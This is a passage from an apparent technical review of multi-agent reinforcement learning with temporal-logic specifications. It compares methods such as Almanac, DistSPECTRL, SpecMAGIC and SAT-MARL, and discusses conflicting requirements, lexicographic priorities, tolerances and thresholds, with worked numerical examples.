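Ordinary discounting could make the agents prefer a fast, risky route to a slow, reliable one. Suppose the reliable route satisfies a specification with probability 0.9 after 20 steps, and the risky route with probability 0.6 after 2 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reliable route is worth 0.9 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.32 and the risky one 0.6 × 0.95² ≈ 0.54. Almanac instead gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and discounts by γ only after such a visit. A run with infinitely many visits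 is then worth 1/(1 − γ), however many steps separate them.

Runs with only a few visits still earn some reward, so γ must be close enough to 1. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always makes five visits and then fails has a value of about 4.1, while a policy that satisfies the specification 40% of the time, and otherwise makes no visits, has a value of 4. With γ = 0.99, the values are 4.9 and 40, so the second policy correctly ranks higher. Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable γ exists, but its value depends on the game, which the agents don't know in advance.

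Almanac guarantees that the agents approach a Nash equilibrium if each stores only its own policy, but this equilibrium may not be the best joint policy. If every agent stores the whole joint policy and they share a random seed, Almanac guarantees that they approach the global optimum, but this takes more memory and computation.

In both cases, the remaining error depends on how flexible the policies are, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. The proof also assumes that the agents can reach any state of the product game from any other under every policy. Taken literally, this assumption excludes the crossing example, because the automaton can't leave the "blocked" state. Almanac's random restarts during training avoid the problem in practice.

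Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on randomly generated games with one to five agents and one or two specifications. After 5,000 training episodes, they compared its weighted score with the true optimum, calculated by the program PRISM. PRISM could solve games with up to 512 states, and fewer when there were more agents. Across the 75 combinations it could handle, the error averaged about 0.21 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.54. For a single specification with weight 1, an error of 0.21 would mean satisfying it in 69% of runs if the best policy satisfied it in 90%. The agents were therefore often far from the optimum they should reach in the long run according to the theory.

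### Meeting each requirement or all of them

A weighted sum of probabilities does not measure how often the agents meet all their requirements in the same run. The table shows three invented policies for the crossing, scored with equal weights.

| Policy | Crossing stays clear | Both robots arrive | Both requirements met | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
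| 3 | 55% | 55% | 10% | 0.55 |

Under policy 1, each run meets both requirements or neither. Under policy 2, the robots arrive only when they block the crossing. The weighted sum gives these two policies the same score, and it gives a higher score to policy 3, which meets both requirements in only one run in ten.

In general, if the agents meet two requirements with probabilities p and q, they meet both with a probability between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. This range is narrow when both probabilities are high. If each is 99%, the agents meet both requirements at least 98% of the time. But agents that meet each of ten requirements in 95% of runs may meet all ten in only half of them.

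A user who needs every requirement met in the same run should join the requirements with "and" and maximise the probability of the combined formula. But agents then get no credit for meeting nine requirements out of ten, so they may have little to learn from early in training.

### DistSPECTRL: local and global tasks

*DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) maximises the probability of satisfying the whole specification. To address the lack of early feedback, it gives each agent partial credit, which increases as the agent gets further through its tasks and closer to completing the next one.

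The specification language distinguishes local tasks, which each agent completes at its own pace, from global tasks, which depend on the state of the whole team. For example, warehouse robots might make deliveries separately but have to gather for inspection at the same time. A central automaton that tracks K local tasks for N agents needs on the order of Kᴺ states. If each agent has its own automaton instead, the total is on the order of NK. With three tasks and six agents, that is 18 states instead of 729.

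The agents still need to coordinate when a specification offers a choice, such as "either visit P separately or all meet at Q". If one agent goes to Q while the others go to P, the team fails. When they reach such a choice, the agents wait for one another and decide by majority vote. Even after training, they also need information about the whole team to check global tasks.

Eappen and Jagannathan also tried training small groups, then merging them into larger ones. The table shows how often teams satisfied two navigation specifications.

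| Specification | Agents | Central automaton | Separate copies | Separate copies, growing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet at two places in turn | 6 | 99.0% | 80.7% | 97.8% |
| Meet at two places in turn | 10 | 99.3% | 72.3% | 97.0% |
| Visit one place separately, then meet at two others | 6 | 0% | 0% | 94.1% |

Separate copies of the automaton did not help when every task was global. When the specification included a local task, only training in growing groups worked for six agents. In a StarCraft task where eight units repeatedly retreated and then moved back into shooting range, separate copies reached 86.8% without training in growing groups, while the central automaton reached 0%.

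### SpecRLBench: single-agent methods in a team

DistSPECTRL trains agents for one specification at a time. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik et al., 2026) tests whether agents can follow specifications they haven't seen in training. The benchmark includes a task in which several robots move between coloured regions.

Guo and colleagues tested three single-agent methods on this task. They trained each policy with one robot and then copied it to all the robots. A central coordinator tracked the overall specification, and collisions did not count. The table shows success rates on tasks that end after a finite time.

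| Type of specification | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each robot | 60% | 63% | 80% |
| Shared tasks | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| A mixture | 63% | 57% | 80% |

Shared tasks were the hardest for all three methods, but not because the robots broke safety rules. On these tasks, GenZ-LTL ran out of time in about 30% of runs and violated the specification in only 1%. Guo and colleagues point out that some specifications require robots to communicate, for instance when one must wait for another to finish part of its task, and these methods give them no way to do so. The results are therefore a baseline for methods designed for teams and don't show how well such methods could do.

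*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, presents a method for teams. A central planner splits the specification into small tasks of the form "reach this region and avoid that one", and decides when each robot starts its next task. The robots train together and learn to avoid one another. With three robots, the method satisfied 91% of specifications that combined individual tasks, ordering and simultaneous arrival, and 83% when the specifications were longer than those used to train the baseline.

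### When requirements conflict

Sometimes no policy can meet every requirement. The designer can then weigh the requirements against one another, have the system report failure, or rank them.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, take the first approach. In their simulated factory, up to eight agents carry items between machines. They turned the factory's requirements into one score:

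| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completing a task | +1 |
| Each time step | −0.1 |
| Using a machine | −0.2 |
| Leaving the permitted paths | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Moving during an emergency stop | −1 |

The full set of penalties reduced violations with both four and eight agents, but slowed production only with eight. When some of the penalties were introduced gradually during training, agents trained by independent Q-learning had almost as few violations as with the full penalties from the start, and finished almost as quickly as agents trained without penalties.

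The emergency stop created a conflict because agents could finish sooner by ignoring it. Six agents trained with all the penalties from the start obeyed the signal but failed to finish within the 50 steps allowed. When Ritz and colleagues introduced the penalties halfway through training, the agents both obeyed and finished. The final weights were the same in both cases, so the earlier failure came from how the agents learned, not from the weights. Ritz and colleagues call the emergency stop a hard constraint, but the weights still let agents trade it against speed, since one violation is penalized as much as ten steps of delay.

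SpecMAGIC's planner searches for a sequence of small tasks that satisfies every part of the specification, and returns "Failure" if it finds none within a set number of attempts. If a suitable sequence exists, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, but a failure report doesn't prove that none exists. The planner also doesn't account for how the robots move, so a plan it returns may fail in practice.

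A failure report is most useful before deployment, when somebody can still change the requirements. A deployed robot has to do something, even if it only stops, and the choice of fallback implies that some requirements matter more than others.

An opponent makes it harder to say whether a specification can be met. Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, give the example of a ship that must reach a port by one of two routes without meeting a pirate. If the ship has to commit to a route first, the pirate can wait there, but if the pirate has to commit first, the ship can take the other route. Specifications in their language therefore state which side chooses its strategy first. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) looks for a policy that satisfies the specification with at least a chosen probability, rather than with certainty, whatever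 an adversary does within given limits.

### Strict priorities

Lexicographic ordering ranks requirements by priority, and is named after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define it in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* as keeping the policies with the highest value on the first objective, then, among these, keeping those with the highest value on the second, and so on.

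Suppose the delivery company ranks safety above deliveries and has three policies:

| Policy | Days without a collision | Deliveries per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.1% | 0 |
| Normal | 99.0% | 100 |
| Hasty | 95.0% | 200 |

A strict ranking selects the cautious policy, giving up all deliveries for a tenth of a percentage point of safety. A weighted sum would make the same choice only if each percentage point were worth more than 1,000 deliveries a day, and a smaller difference in safety would require a larger weight. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes how, in general, even an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outweighs a large gain on the second. This may suit a critical safety requirement, but lower priorities then matter only when there is an exact tie. Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so small errors in the safety estimates could determine which policy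 is selected.

### Tolerances and thresholds

The usual remedy is a tolerance, which treats small differences as ties. If the company tolerates a loss of half a percentage point in safety, the normal policy qualifies and wins on deliveries. With a tolerance of five points, the hasty policy wins. A tolerance brings back a trade-off between the objectives but limits how much safety the company can lose.

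Skalse and colleagues apply the tolerance to individual actions. Their agent learns a separate Q-value for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose first Q-value is within τ of the best, then compares those on the second objective in the same way. They prove that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than every difference between the values of two actions. This presumably means every nonzero difference, since the condition would otherwise exclude exact ties, and without ties the first objective would determine every action. Designers generally can't know this limit in advance.

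Small losses can add up over many steps, so the total loss on the first objective is only guaranteed to be at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1. If the first objective is the probability of avoiding a collision, a limit of 1 guarantees nothing, because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. Guaranteeing a total loss of at most 0.01 would require τ = 0.0001.

A threshold instead treats all values above a fixed level as equally good. With a threshold of 99%, the company would choose the normal policy. With a threshold of 99.5%, which no policy reaches, it would choose the safest policy available, whereas a constraint at that level would have no solution. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that earlier learning methods of this kind were heuristics without guarantees, and that some failed to reach the goal.

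With a tolerance, the designer doesn't need to know what level of safety is possible, but the choice of policy depends on the safest one available. Suppose the robots could also stay in the depot and never collide. With a tolerance of half a point, the normal policy would no longer qualify, and the robots would stay in the depot.

Something similar happened in an experiment by Skalse and colleagues, where a single agent had to cross a grid while avoiding unsafe squares. Their Q-learning version was the safest of the methods tested but earned no reward. Two policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two established methods for constrained learning, and earned more reward than either. In another test, a car had to cross a busy intersection. With every method, the car collided about as often as one that acted at random, although it learned to reach its destination more often. Skalse and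 colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent still improves on its second objective. For a real car, it would be better to report that the first objective hadn't been achieved.

### Strict priorities with several agents

Almanac ranks a team's objectives strictly, preferring faster joint policies only among those with the same weighted probability of satisfying the specifications. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025) plans collision-free paths for several agents whose costs have a strict order. Its method can handle up to ten objectives because it looks for one solution instead of a whole Pareto front. It is a planning method, so the agents don't learn by trial and error.

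*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) proves that two opponents who take turns can play optimally without randomness. They only have to remember which objectives have already been met or violated. The result requires directly opposed interests and a known game.

If agents move simultaneously and have different rankings, there may be no Nash equilibrium. Suppose a guard and an intruder each choose gate A or gate B. The guard wants to be at the same gate as the intruder, and the intruder wants to avoid the guard. If these were their only objectives, the only equilibrium would be for both to choose each gate half of the time. Now suppose the guard's second priority is saving energy, and gate A is closer. When the intruder chooses each gate equally often, the guard is equally likely to catch the intruder at either, so the guard always goes to A. The intruder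 then always goes to B, and the guard wants to follow. Giving energy a small weight instead of strict second priority would restore an equilibrium, in which the intruder chooses A slightly less than half of the time, just enough to offset the guard's energy saving.
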